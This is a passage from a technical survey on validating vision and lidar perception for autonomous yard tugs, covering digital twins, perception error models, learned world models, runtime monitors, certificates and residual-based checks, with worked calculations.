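A simulated site can also supply training data. Shahbaz and Agarwal (2025), in *High-Fidelity Digital Twins for Bridging the Sim2Real Gap in LiDAR-Based ITS Perception*, built a twin of a junction in Hannover where other researchers had recorded LUMPI, a public set of roadside lidar data. They took a 3D model from a satellite map service, cropped it, and removed floating fragments and the blurred shapes of passing cars. They then added accurate lanes, imported everything into the driving simulator CARLA, and generated traffic with roughly the same mix of vehicles as at the real junction. They gave the virtual lidars the same specifications as the real ones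 and placed them at positions estimated from a single real scan, in which the rotating lasers leave circles on the ground.

Researchers trained one car detector on data from the digital twin and an identical one on real data, then tested both on real scans from the junction. Average precision, which summarizes precision over the whole range of recall, was 44.74% for the detector trained on the twin's data and 42.70% for the other. The 4.8% advantage they report is relative; the absolute difference is about 2 percentage points. They attribute it to the larger synthetic dataset, which had 10,000 frames, compared with 8,120 in the real one.

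To explain why training on the twin worked, they measured how far its data were from the real data in four ways:

- The *Chamfer distance* takes each point in one scan, finds the nearest point in the other, and adds up these distances.
- The *maximum mean discrepancy* compares the average features of the two datasets, where the features are numbers that the detector's own network calculates from a scan.
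- The *earth mover's distance* is another name for the Wasserstein distance, which Project Bluebird used for aircraft descents, applied here to the features.
- The *Fréchet distance* compares the averages of the features and also how they vary together.

All four are zero for identical data.

| Distance from the twin's data | Same junction | V2X-Real, another site | A9, another site |
|---|---|---|---|
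| Chamfer | 0.32 | 6.54 | 16.66 |
| maximum mean discrepancy | 0.00001 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| earth mover's | 0.99 | 1.36 | 1.55 |
| Fréchet | 0.21 | 1.41 | 3.89 |

The twin is closest to its own junction on every measure, but this is an easy test, because the other sites have different streets and different sensors. Comparing two real recordings of the same junction would be more informative, because it would show how small the distances could be.

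The study is good evidence that the twin can be used for training, because a detector that learned only from the twin could find real cars. The twin must therefore reproduce much of what makes a car recognizable in a lidar scan. But the study provides little evidence about testing, because Shahbaz and Agarwal evaluated both detectors only on real scans. To show that the twin is a valid test site, they would have had to run the same detector in the twin and at the junction and find that it missed the same cars. A twin can be good enough for training even if a detector misses different cars in it than at the real junction.

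#### What a later team found missing

Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, used the twin's data in a public competition and won the Hannover track. Most of their improvement came from correcting the twin:

- It contained no walking pedestrians.
- Its cars covered about 3.4 by 1.4 metres, against 4.0 by 1.8 metres for real ones, and had about half as many lidar points at the same distance.
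- Its coordinates were 1.25 metres off along one axis, which is six times the error that the yard's reference may have.

They found another omission in a twin of a second site, in Los Angeles. Two thirds of the boxes that their detector confidently labelled as pedestrians were on bollards, bins, signposts, shrubs and parked bikes, none of which the twin contained. A test inside that twin could not have produced these false detections. The yard has many similar objects, so an operator who leaves them out of the simulated copy will underestimate how often the tugs stop unnecessarily.

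Chen and Kuo also raised the realism score of synthetic scans without modelling any objects. The competition scored the scans with measures much like the four above, applied to points pooled from 50 frames. The Hannover twin's raw data scored 0.589. Chen and Kuo then divided the junction into small cells and adjusted the number of points in each to match real scans. About 29% of the resulting points came from the twin, and the rest were placed at random within their cells. The score rose to 0.947, compared with 0.949 between two sets of real scans. A high score of this kind therefore cannot show that a detector would recognize a simulated person as it would a real one.

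### Simulating the detector's mistakes

To find out how the tugs respond when the list is wrong, the operator doesn't need images at all. A *perception error model* takes the true positions of objects in a simulation and outputs the flawed list that a detector might have produced. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write this as

PEM(*W*) ≈ *W* + *E*,

where *W* is the true list of objects and *E* the combined error of the sensors and the software that interprets their data. The vehicle's driving software then responds to *W* + *E*, as it would on the road. This avoids simulating sensors, which takes a lot of computing power and is hard to do accurately.

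The model has to cover missed and phantom objects, wrong classes, wrong measurements such as position or size, and how each of these changes over time. Piazzoni and colleagues estimated the errors from recorded data and used such models to compare camera, lidar and combined systems in three city scenarios. They also cite work on emergency braking by Innes and others, who argue that photorealistic images are unnecessary as long as the simulated errors follow the same distribution as the real ones.

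A simulation should reproduce the timing of the detector's errors as well as their frequency. Suppose the yard's detector misses a person in 5% of frames. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing that person in five given consecutive frames is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. If the misses instead come in runs that average ten frames, because a person stays crouched or the sun stays low, the chance is 0.05 × 0.9⁴, or about 1 in 30. Both models have the same recall, but in the second a tug will often exceed the five-frame limit set for the yard, so an operator who simulated the misses as independent would wrongly conclude that the tugs were safe.

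An error model can only reproduce mistakes that someone has already measured. It can test how the tugs respond to the detector's known errors, but not whether the detector fails on a new kind of trolley. If the operator measured the errors against a reference that misses the same people as the detector, the model will also leave out those misses.

### Learned world models as the test site

Building a simulated yard by hand takes time, and a learned world model might avoid most of this work. The model takes an image and a sequence of actions and generates the images that would follow, based on patterns in its training recordings. The operator could give it a photograph of the lane and a tug's driving commands and get back a video of the tug moving past the workers.

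A generated video lacks one of the main advantages of simulation, a list of true positions, so something else has to judge what happened in it. In robotics this is often another AI model, which can also make mistakes.

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, July 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, distinguishes models that produce convincing views from models that also represent geometry and physics. A generated scene can look right even if its buildings have no stable structure or its fire and water move in impossible ways. The brief reviews existing benchmarks and concludes that none gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. It recommends that safety rules keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist.

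The brief also warns against using one world model both to train and to test a system. If the model understates how easily a car skids in rain, the car learns to drive too fast and still passes the test, because the test contains the same error. This is a common-cause error, like those of the two cameras on one mast.

#### Failures that turn into successes

These models tend to predict success for actions that fail in reality. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a recording in which a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails. The world model Wan2.2 generated a video of the same attempt in which the robot lifts the carton cleanly, with no visible flaw. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed.

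In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot movements and carried them out to see which ones failed. On 484 failures in one set of simulated tasks, a released world model wrongly predicted success 79% of the time. More training on the standard data made no difference, but training on altered movements and their actual outcomes lowered the figure to between 30% and 43% in four runs. With a physical arm, 27 of 30 predictions for failed movements looked more like success than failure after training on successes alone, compared with 10 of 30 after training on altered movements and their outcomes.

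The repair also raised the share of successful movements that the model wrongly predicted would fail, from 31% to 38% in the best of the four runs. On another set of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successes. A test of a world model therefore needs both successes and failures. In the yard, a model trained on ordinary footage, in which people nearly always step out of a tug's way, might generate people who step aside even when the tug brakes too late.

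#### How well they predict real results

Several studies nevertheless report close agreement with real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared a world model's predictions with 90 real sessions for each of six control programs. GPT-5 judged success from the generated videos. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983. However, the world model received each program's sequence of actions in advance, so the study did not test whether the programs would have chosen the same actions in response to generated images.

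*RoboWorld* (2026) let eight programs respond to generated images, and its ranking of them closely matched a real-world leaderboard after only 100 hours of high-end chip time. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that scores in its learned simulator correlated strongly with real scores on four tasks, though the simulated scores were slightly higher. It drew the 20 starting positions for each task from the same range as the model's training data, which is the easiest case.

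A world model's predictions can correlate highly with real results and still have large errors. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains that the correlation measures whether programs that do well in reality also do well in the model. If three programs succeed 60%, 70% and 80% of the time and a world model predicts 85%, 90% and 95%, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the model predicts fewer than half of the failures.

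Other results are much weaker. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models against reference runs of five control programs. The best correlation for success rates was 0.597, and the models' estimates of how often the programs made planning and execution errors were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated the performance of the weakest programs most, which made good and bad programs look more alike. Its own model agreed better with the reference results, but those came from a conventional simulator rather than a real robot. *PolaRiS* (2025) obtained strong correlations with reality from a simulator based on scanned scenes, and judged that video models needed further advances before they could be widely useful for such tests.

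The disagreement probably has more than one cause, since the studies used different models, tasks and control programs. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulator tuned on familiar programs may misrank a program that enters new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which draws on 324,000 hand-annotated runs, recommends judging world models on long and unfamiliar sequences rather than on the visual quality of short clips. All of these figures concern robots handling objects, so they are only indirect evidence about a camera that must find people in a yard.

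In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), of the University of York, argues that even excellent predictions are not enough for safety assurance. Prediction estimates what is likely to happen, whereas assurance needs justified confidence that a system stays within acceptable limits when conditions change. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how a loss of visibility affects the camera, or at what point the vehicle should stop. Most world models also come without a statement of their assumptions or the limits within which they hold.

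This matters less if engineers keep those assumptions outside the model, in an assurance case like Project Bluebird's, and support them with paired tests. The yard's operator could then use a world model to search for failures, for example by generating thousands of variations on a person stepping out from behind a trailer. If the detector misses someone in one variation, a colleague can act out the scene with the tugs switched off. If it misses nobody, the operator has learned very little, because the model may not have generated the cases that the real detector gets wrong.

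## Comparing a camera's detections with the reference during operation

Once the tugs are running, a *runtime monitor* compares the detector's list with the reference about ten times a second. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system in operation and reports when a stated property fails. The reference gives positions in metres on a map and the detector gives boxes in pixels, so most of the work lies in making the two comparable:

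1. Align the clocks of the camera and the reference.
2. Find the camera's position and angle in the yard's coordinates.
3. Project each person in the reference into the image.
4. Set aside anyone the camera cannot see.
5. Pair the projected boxes with the detector's boxes.
6. Label each difference.
7. Raise an alarm only if a difference persists over several frames.

### From the map to the image

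The simplest way to align clocks is to trigger all the sensors together. *CoInfra* (2025), a network of roadside sensor stations, triggered its cameras and lidars every 100 milliseconds, and most captures fell within 5 milliseconds of the intended moment. Without the shared trigger, captures were up to about 40 milliseconds off, and the earliest and latest stations could be almost 100 milliseconds apart. A lidar also takes time to scan, so it may measure a person slightly before or after the camera photographs them. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) projected the lidar points from a car, a bicycle and a pedestrian into the camera image and counted how many landed inside each object's outline. For one camera, a delay of 30 milliseconds gave the best overall fit, although 25 was slightly better for distant people and cars.

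To calibrate the camera, a program searches for the position and angles that would place surveyed marks where they appear in the image. Even an existing camera with poor records can be used. *Digital twins to alleviate the need for real field data* (2024) started with a traffic camera's lens data and its height of 5.5 metres, then used optimization to find its angles and the rest of its position.

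A mistake in the coordinates can make every comparison fail. Upganlawar (2026), in *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling*, describes an entry in a competition to detect road users with a roadside lidar. Early submissions scored zero for every class because the detections were in the lidar's coordinates and the organizers' reference was in the map's. Converting the detections raised mean average precision from 0 to 0.19. The organizers then corrected their reference, but the error returned in the final round and the score fell to zero again. Upganlawar ruled out a fault in the detector because identical boxes had scored above zero before. If the yard's monitor suddenly reports only mismatches, the operator should check the coordinates first.

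With the camera calibrated, the monitor can convert a point in the yard into camera coordinates: *X* metres to the right of the lens's axis, *Y* metres below it and *Z* metres ahead. The pinhole formula then gives the point's place in the image:

*u* = *u*₀ + *fX*/*Z*,  *v* = *v*₀ + *fY*/*Z*,

where (*u*₀, *v*₀) is the centre of the image and *f* the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 0.5 metres wide spans 1,000 × 0.5 / 40 = 12.5 pixels at 40 metres and 50 pixels at 10 metres. To get a whole box, the monitor projects the corners of a person-sized block and draws the smallest rectangle around them. A wide-angle lens bends straight lines, so its images need correcting first.

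An error of half a degree in the camera's angle shifts everything in the image by about 9 pixels. The shifted box around a person 10 metres away still has an IoU of 0.70 with the correct box, but at 40 metres the IoU is only 0.18.

The next step is to work out which people the camera can see. Suppose the camera is 6 metres up a mast, and the far edge of a container 2.6 metres high is 20 metres from the mast. The line of sight over that edge reaches the ground about 35 metres from the mast. Behind the container, a person 1.75 metres tall is completely hidden up to 25 metres from the mast and partly hidden from there to 35 metres. To check each person's visibility, the monitor can draw lines from the camera to several points on the person and test whether anything in the twin blocks them. It should trim the projected boxes of partly hidden people to match what the camera sees. It should keep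 fully hidden people in the reference, because a tug can still hit them, and mark them as unchecked.

This step depends on the twin having the right containers. If a container has been removed but is still in the twin, the monitor will not flag the detector's failure to report a person who is now in full view. If a new container is missing from the twin, the monitor will wrongly report a missed detection whenever someone walks behind it.

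### Matching and labelling

To match the two sets of boxes, the monitor rules out pairs that are too far apart, then chooses the combination with the best total fit. It uses each box only once, so that one detection cannot count for two people standing together.

Groups need this care because detectors often fail on them. A detector tends to draw several boxes around one object, and a step called *non-maximum suppression* removes boxes that overlap a more confident one. In Upganlawar's entry, this step also removed correct boxes when people stood next to each other. Raising the overlap threshold for pedestrian boxes from 0.3 to 0.7 increased mean average precision from 0.075 to 0.430. Switching the step off for pedestrians lowered it to 0.038, because the duplicate boxes remained.

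The monitor should match objects by position before it compares their classes. Upganlawar found that the detector located many trucks but labelled them as ordinary vehicles. A program that matches each class separately would count each of these trucks as both a missed truck and a phantom vehicle. When a person in the yard is listed as a pallet, the operator needs to see a single error.

| After matching | Label |
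|---|---|
| a visible person in the reference has no partner | missed |
| a listed person has no partner, at a spot the reference covers | phantom |
| partners are farther apart than the tolerance | misplaced |
| partners have different classes | misclassified |
| the person is out of the camera's view, or the reference reading is too old | unchecked |

These labels are provisional, since the reference may be the side that is wrong.

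Most single-frame differences are harmless. If one frame in a hundred produces a false mismatch, the yard would have 360 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second. Requiring five mismatches in a row would remove nearly all of them if they were independent, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a vest on a fence post. It would also never flag a detector that finds a person in only one frame out of five, which a rule of four mismatches in the last five frames would catch.

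Waiting also uses up stopping distance. The yard's earlier calculation allowed the detector five frames to list a new person, which required a clear view of them from 10 metres. If the monitor waits for the same five frames and the reference arrives 0.2 seconds late, the tug and the person move another 0.7 metres closer together. The reference must therefore cover people from 10.7 metres for the alarm to come in time. The monitor can wait longer before reporting phantoms because they only cause delays.

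### When the reference is late

Suppose a person 40 metres from the camera walks across its view at 1.5 m/s, and the reference is 0.2 seconds late. In that time they walk 0.3 metres, so the reference's box is 1,000 × 0.3 / 40 = 7.5 pixels behind the detector's. Each box is 12.5 pixels wide. The boxes overlap by 5 pixels and together span 20, so the IoU is 0.25. The detector is right, but the IoU is below the usual matching threshold of 0.5, so the monitor reports a missed person and a false detection next to them.

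The result is the same at any distance from the camera. For a person of width *w* who has moved sideways by *s*,

IoU = (*w* − *s*) / (*w* + *s*),

and the distance cancels out. To keep the IoU at 0.5 or more, the shift may be at most a third of the person's width, here 0.17 metres, which they walk in 0.11 seconds. The limits set earlier for the yard's reference allow an error of up to 0.35 metres, which could lower the IoU to 0.18. A reference can therefore meet its specification and still cause false alarms if the monitor matches by overlap.

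Makers of driving datasets have run into the same problem. *nuScenes* (2019) matches detections to reference objects by the distance between their centres on the ground, because a small position error can leave a pedestrian's detected box with no overlap with the reference box. *Argoverse* (2019) notes that tracking pedestrians at the same IoU as buses takes "orders of magnitude more positional precision".

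There are three common remedies. The monitor can *predict forward*, moving each person in the reference by their last known speed times the delay. It can match people by their distance apart on the ground, for example accepting any pair within 1 metre. Or it can lower the IoU threshold, for example to 0.2, so that boxes with less overlap still match. The table shows the effect of each remedy for a person 40 metres from the camera. The program locates people by the bottom edge of their box, so if a box leaves out a person's legs, the program places that person too far away.

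| Situation | IoU at least 0.5 | Same, after predicting forward | Within 1 m on the ground | IoU at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct box, person walking steadily | **false alarm** | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| correct box, person stopped 0.2 s ago | accepted | **false alarm** | accepted | accepted |
| box covers the top 60% of a standing person, who appears 5.3 m too far away | **error missed** | **error missed** | caught | **error missed** |
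| box covers the top quarter, so the person appears 11 m too far away | caught | caught | caught | **error missed** |
| worker missed, but a bollard 0.8 m to the side listed as a person | caught | caught | **error missed** | caught |

Lowering the overlap threshold is the worst choice for the yard, because it lets through boxes that place people many metres from where they are. Some of these boxes pass even at the usual threshold of 0.5, so overlap alone can't show that a position is within tolerance.

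Matching on the ground catches both of these errors but can confuse neighbouring objects. A survey map can reveal the bollard. Ground positions also become less certain with distance. At 40 metres, moving the bottom of the box by one pixel changes the calculated distance by about 0.27 metres, while moving the box sideways by one pixel shifts the position by 0.04 metres. When matching, the operator can therefore allow more error along the line of sight than across it, then apply the yard's stricter tolerance to the resulting pairs.

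Predicting forward works well over short delays. *CoopTrack* (2025), a system that combines a vehicle's data with roadside data, lost 15.3% of its mean average precision when the roadside data were 500 milliseconds late, but only 3.8% with prediction. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026) found that its correction handled delays of 200 to 300 milliseconds but performed much worse at 700. But prediction can hide errors. If the detector's tracking software fills gaps by assuming that people keep walking, and the reference does the same, both may show a worker leaving the lane when the worker has actually stopped in it.

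A fourth option avoids guessing by comparing each late reading with the detector's list from the same moment. This requires accurate timestamps on the readings, and the monitor must store the detector's recent lists. This method hides no errors, but every alarm comes 0.2 seconds later, which corresponds to the 0.7 metres calculated above. It seems the best trade-off for the yard as long as the delay stays short.

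Delay may matter less for vehicles than for people. *CoMET* (2026) found that when a car received roadside detections 400 milliseconds late, average precision for vehicles fell only from 70.6% to 68.3%. Errors in the calibration and in the car's estimate of its own position lowered precision more. The car had its own lidar, so it did not depend entirely on the late data.

Correcting for both position errors and delay is harder than correcting for either alone. *CoAnchor* (2026) tested a position correction followed by a delay correction on data that arrived 100 milliseconds late. Adding the position correction lowered average precision from 78.8% to 73.2% even when the positions had no added error. With position errors of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees, average precision was 60.7%, slightly below the 62.2% the vehicle achieved without outside data. An operator should therefore test each correction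 on recorded data from the yard before adding it to the monitor.

### Monitors with weaker references

Many sites have no live data on people apart from the detector's. A monitor can then fall back on general rules, a second sensor on the same vehicle, or raw measurements that do not depend on a neural network.

#### Rules over time and space

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a monitor that checks a detector's output against rules written in a formal language. The language can refer to objects, their boxes and confidence scores, and how these change from frame to frame. They tested two rules:

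- If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is not near the edge of the image, it must also have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7.
- An object's box must overlap its own box from the previous frame by at least 30% of its area.

At ten frames a second, a person walking across the yard moves 0.15 metres between frames, so 70% of a box 0.5 metres wide still overlaps the box from the previous frame. For someone running at 3 m/s, the overlap is 40%. Both pass the overlap check, but a box that jumps from one person to another usually fails it.

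Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the monitor in the CARLA driving simulator, with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping out. Checking a frame took about 7 millionths of a second with two objects and about 600 millionths with ten, so the monitor is easily fast enough for a scene with ten objects. They don't report how many detection errors it caught or how many false alarms it raised.

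The rules cover only objects that the detector reports, which leaves a large gap. If the detector never lists a worker, it breaks neither rule. If it lists a worker and then loses them, it breaks the first rule only when the worker reappears, because that rule starts from objects in the current frame and checks earlier frames. The detector also breaks this rule when it correctly lists someone as soon as they step out from behind a container.

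Two of the tool's developers later worked on a monitor that estimates distances and clearances directly from images, described in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026). It calculates a lower bound on how far a scene is from breaking a rule, such as a minimum clearance. The bound holds with a chosen probability, and users can change the rule without retraining the monitor. The guarantee held in tests on real driving data from Waymo, but it assumes that new recordings resemble those used for calibration, so a bound calibrated in summer may not hold in snow. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies rules to a neural network's numerical summary of sensor data instead of object lists. Its results agreed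 closely with ground truth in robot handling tasks.

#### Camera against lidar

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) describes a *dependability cage* that compares a camera's object list with a lidar's. The cage calculates a region of interest around the vehicle from its speed, steering and size, and ignores objects outside it. Within the region, every object on one list must match an object on the other with a similar class, distance, width and height. Because the sensors work at different rates, the cage removes detections only once they are older than a time limit, and reports an inconsistency if they were never matched.

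The team tested it with a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. A wooden dummy that only the lidar detected caused an alarm inside the region but not outside it. A traffic light that both sensors detected caused no alarm. All three results were as intended, but they show only that the program works and don't measure how often it would catch a real error. The team plans tests with moving objects.

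This monitor can detect a worker who never appears on the camera's list if the lidar side finds them. But it treats two empty lists as consistent, so it reports nothing if both miss the same person. That risk was higher than one would expect with two sensors, because both lists came from the same type of neural network, YOLO Nano. The lidar camera also supplied the distance measurements, so comparing distances may reveal little about errors in those measurements.

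*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys several related checks. One transfers each detection from one camera of a stereo pair to the other and looks for objects detected in only one of the two images. Another predicts how well a pedestrian detector will work at a place from its performance on earlier visits, and the prediction determines whether the robot may drive itself there. This second check suits a fixed camera, which views the same places every day. The yard's operator could record where in the image the detector usually fails and make the tugs slow down in the matching parts of the yard.

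#### Certificates

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a form of certified perception in which the vehicle's main software must justify each action with a *certificate*, a selection of sensor readings showing that the action is safe. A small separate monitor checks the certificate without interpreting the scene. In the full design, the sensors sign their readings so that the main software can select readings but not fabricate them.

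Before the vehicle can drive ahead, the software must supply lidar points that cover the whole cross-section of the path. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the path, and that the gaps between them are small enough. Each point shows that the laser travelled that far without hitting anything. If neighbouring points are at most 20 centimetres apart in both directions, nothing wider and taller than 20 centimetres can be standing between the lidar and the points. If the software overlooks a worker within the stopping distance, the monitor rejects the points, either because some of them lie on the worker and are too close or because leaving those out creates a gap.

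Jackson and colleagues dropped confetti in front of a model car to imitate snow. The main software removed the points on the confetti, and the remaining points were still dense enough for the monitor to approve the certificate. The team then made the software wrongly remove points on plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate because of the gaps. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepared the certificate, including libraries. It was short enough for the team to prove by hand that it met its specification.

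The team also tried certificates for lane markings, using recordings from the driver-assistance system openpilot. The monitor found several incorrect lane lines, but it also rejected a correct one because the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, too slow for ten frames a second. The team added lidar to catch lines that looked right in the image but were not on the road. When they placed one of two tape lines on a raised platform, the combined monitor rejected that line because its points were above the ground.

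In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues extend the lidar certificate to individual objects. Their monitor also checks that the points assigned to one object are close together and move at compatible speeds, so that the software cannot merge a pedestrian with a car. They tested it on four simulated scenes, one based on the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking with a bicycle. In that scene, the monitor would have ordered emergency braking. The checks don't allow for sensor noise, and a surface at a steep angle to the lidar can cause a false rejection.

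The three approaches would behave differently in the yard:

| Situation | PerceMon's two rules | Camera against lidar | Lidar certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| camera's detector never lists a worker in the lane | no alarm | alarm if the lidar list has them | tug stops |
| both neural networks miss a crouching worker | no alarm | no alarm | tug stops if the worker is larger than the permitted gaps |
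| worker steps out from behind a container, correctly listed | false alarm | no alarm | tug stops if the worker is within stopping distance |
| empty cardboard box in the lane | no alarm | no alarm if the lists agree | tug stops |

The certificate is the strongest of the three checks for missed people, because it requires evidence that the lane is empty instead of relying on a second list that may omit the same person. However, it causes unnecessary stops because it uses only an obstacle's size and position. It can also miss thin objects that fall between measurements. Stopping for a cardboard box is a minor problem for a slow tug, so this method suits the yard better than a motorway.

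### Comparing the live image with a rendered view

A monitor can also compare whole images, without a list of objects. It uses a 3D model of the yard to render what the camera should see, then looks for differences in the live picture. Recent work mostly uses *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs fitted to photographs. A computer can then quickly render the scene from any position.

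*Changes in Real Time* (Galappaththige, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that locates each new image by matching its details with earlier photographs, then renders the same view from the model. It compares the two images pixel by pixel and by features that a neural network extracts from them. It then combines the evidence from all the images so far into one 3D record of what has changed. On 20 recordings of room-sized indoor and outdoor scenes, it processed 11 images a second and reached an F1 score of 0.638, calculated over changed pixels. The program assumes that nothing moves during a visit, but things would move constantly in a working yard.

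Zhu and Julier (2026), in *Learning from Automatic 3D Gaussian Splatting Edits*, train their method for each site by recolouring, removing and shifting objects in the model, so that they know exactly what has changed. For each pixel, they multiply the prior odds of a change by the odds from the current image and the odds from earlier ones. If the prior odds are 1 to 50 and the current and earlier images each favour a change by 10 to 1, the odds become 100 to 50, or 2 to 1. On the same 20 recordings, the new method achieved an average IoU of 67.6% between predicted and real changes, compared with 49.2% for the earlier method, and processed 17 images a second. This is a large improvement within a year, but the predicted outlines of the changes are still far from exact.

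Lighting causes false alarms because the model retains the light from the day the site was photographed. A container 2.6 metres high casts a shadow 4.5 metres long when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, and almost 15 metres long at 10 degrees, so a wide strip of asphalt darkens by evening although nothing has moved. Comparing features is less sensitive to such changes than comparing pixels, but it can overlook real differences between similar objects, such as a bench that has changed colour. Galappaththige and colleagues reduce the problem by combining views from many positions, because reflections change with the viewpoint, but a camera fixed to a mast has only one viewpoint. Zhu and Julier vary the lighting in their training images, but warn that this may not cover unusual conditions.

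Moved furniture, or a moved pallet in the yard, is a different problem because the change is real but irrelevant. Once a forklift has moved a pallet, every later frame differs from the model, so requiring differences to persist makes the alarm more certain instead of removing it. Updating the model would remove the alarm, and took Galappaththige and colleagues an average of 42 seconds per scene. But an automatic update could also add a motionless person to the background. A worker who collapsed in the lane would set off the alarm at first, but would no longer register as a difference after the next update.

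*From Pixels to Primitives* (2026) tries to separate kinds of change by building a second 3D model from the new images and comparing it directly with the first. It scores shape and colour separately, so it can distinguish an added object from a repainted one. This might also help with shadows, which change only the colour of the ground, but one fixed camera cannot supply the views needed for a second model.

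In the yard, a rendered view could still help with objects that the detector was never trained to recognize. The monitor could look for changed areas about the size of a person that neither the list nor the twin accounts for, and send those images to a supervisor. It would not stop a tug for each change, because so many are harmless that the stops would soon halt work in the yard. The supervisor would also have to approve any update to the model.

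## Checking predictions against what happens next

A monitor with a model of how people and vehicles in the yard behave doesn't need the second source of live data that frame-by-frame comparison with a reference requires. The model predicts the next observation, and the monitor uses the difference between the predicted and actual observations as a score. For example, a worker walking along the lane at 1.5 m/s should be 1.5 metres further on a second later. If the list places them 4 metres further on, the worker may have started running, the list entry may now refer to a different person, or the model may be wrong.

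### Residuals

The observed value minus the predicted one is the *residual*, also known as the innovation. Like the normalized distance used for the crane's twin, it has to be judged against the model's own uncertainty. A Kalman filter, the standard program for tracking moving objects, therefore calculates how large each residual should be, given the uncertainty of its prediction and the noise of the sensor. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, gives the usual score, the normalised innovation squared:

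*Z* = *ν*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*ν*,

where *ν* is the residual and *S* its expected covariance. If the errors along the two axes are independent, this means dividing each error by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them.

Suppose the yard's model predicts each worker's position one second ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres on each axis. One worker is then observed 0.9 metres from the predicted position along the lane and 0.3 metres across it. The score is (0.9/0.3)² + (0.3/0.3)² = 9 + 1 = 10. If the model is right and its errors are normally distributed, the score follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each axis. Then 95% of scores are below 5.99, and only about 1 in 150 reaches 10.

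The monitor can calculate this score all winter without ground truth. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) contrasts it with a similar score for the error in the estimated state. That second score requires the true state, so it can be calculated only in simulation or with an external measuring system.

#### Why a run of alarms matters more than one

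Even with a perfect model, about one score in 20 exceeds the 95% limit. With one prediction a second, that is a false alarm about every 20 seconds for each person in view. The monitor can do better by adding up the scores over a window. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) averages them over *K* steps. If the filter's assumptions hold, *K* times this average follows a chi-square distribution with *Km* degrees of freedom, where *m* is the number of values in each measurement.

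Suppose the model uses a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, but ice on the lane slows people to 0.9 m/s. Each prediction is about 0.6 metres off and scores 4, which is below the limit for a single prediction. Ten such scores add up to 40, above the 95% limit of 31.4 for 20 degrees of freedom. A correct model would produce a total that high in only about one in 200 windows of ten predictions. So the total can reveal an error even when every single score is below its limit.

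The average score for two axes should be close to 2. An average far below that is also a warning, because it means the model overstates its uncertainty, which lowers its scores.

Tracking programs complicate this check because they usually ignore measurements that are too far from the prediction, a step known as gating. Gating lowers the average score even if the filter is perfect, as Or shows. With two axes and a limit of 5.99, the average falls from 2 to about 1.68. Choosing the nearest of several candidate measurements lowers it further. If engineers then tune the filter to bring the average back to 2, they set its noise estimate too low, and it rejects more good measurements. To correct for gating, Or divides each score by the expected ratio, here about 0.84.

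Gating causes a more basic problem in the yard. If the monitor scores only the detections that passed the 5.99 limit, it never records a score above 5.99 and so never raises a single-step alarm. As with the crane's error measures, the monitor must count rejected and missing detections separately.

#### When the noise itself changes

Woodcock, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification and runtime monitoring using environment-aware digital twins*, give four reasons why a twin and its system differ even when both work correctly: sensor data arrive late and at intervals, sensors and actuators are noisy, the model is incomplete, and the twin takes time to calculate. To find out how much difference to tolerate, they studied a simulated farm vehicle that was supposed to drive in a straight line. They added random errors to its position, heading, speed and steering, ran 10,000 simulations,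 and recorded how far and for how long it strayed past a limit 0.1 metres to one side.

The proposed monitor can raise two kinds of alert. It first compares the noise in the live signals with the noise in the simulations. If they differ too much, the simulated results no longer apply and the engineers should rerun the simulations. It then compares the vehicle's excursions with the simulated ones, and a clear difference means the vehicle is unsafe. In the yard, tag positions that normally scatter by 0.1 metres might start to scatter by 0.3 metres. The operator would then get the first alert and know that every limit based on the 0.1-metre figure is out of date.

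Woodcock and colleagues also warn that excursions within one run are not independent, because the vehicle may still be steering back from one when the next occurs. They therefore take only the largest and the longest excursion from each run. Alarms in the yard need similar care, because ten alarms about one worker on a scooter are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

### Scoring predicted probabilities

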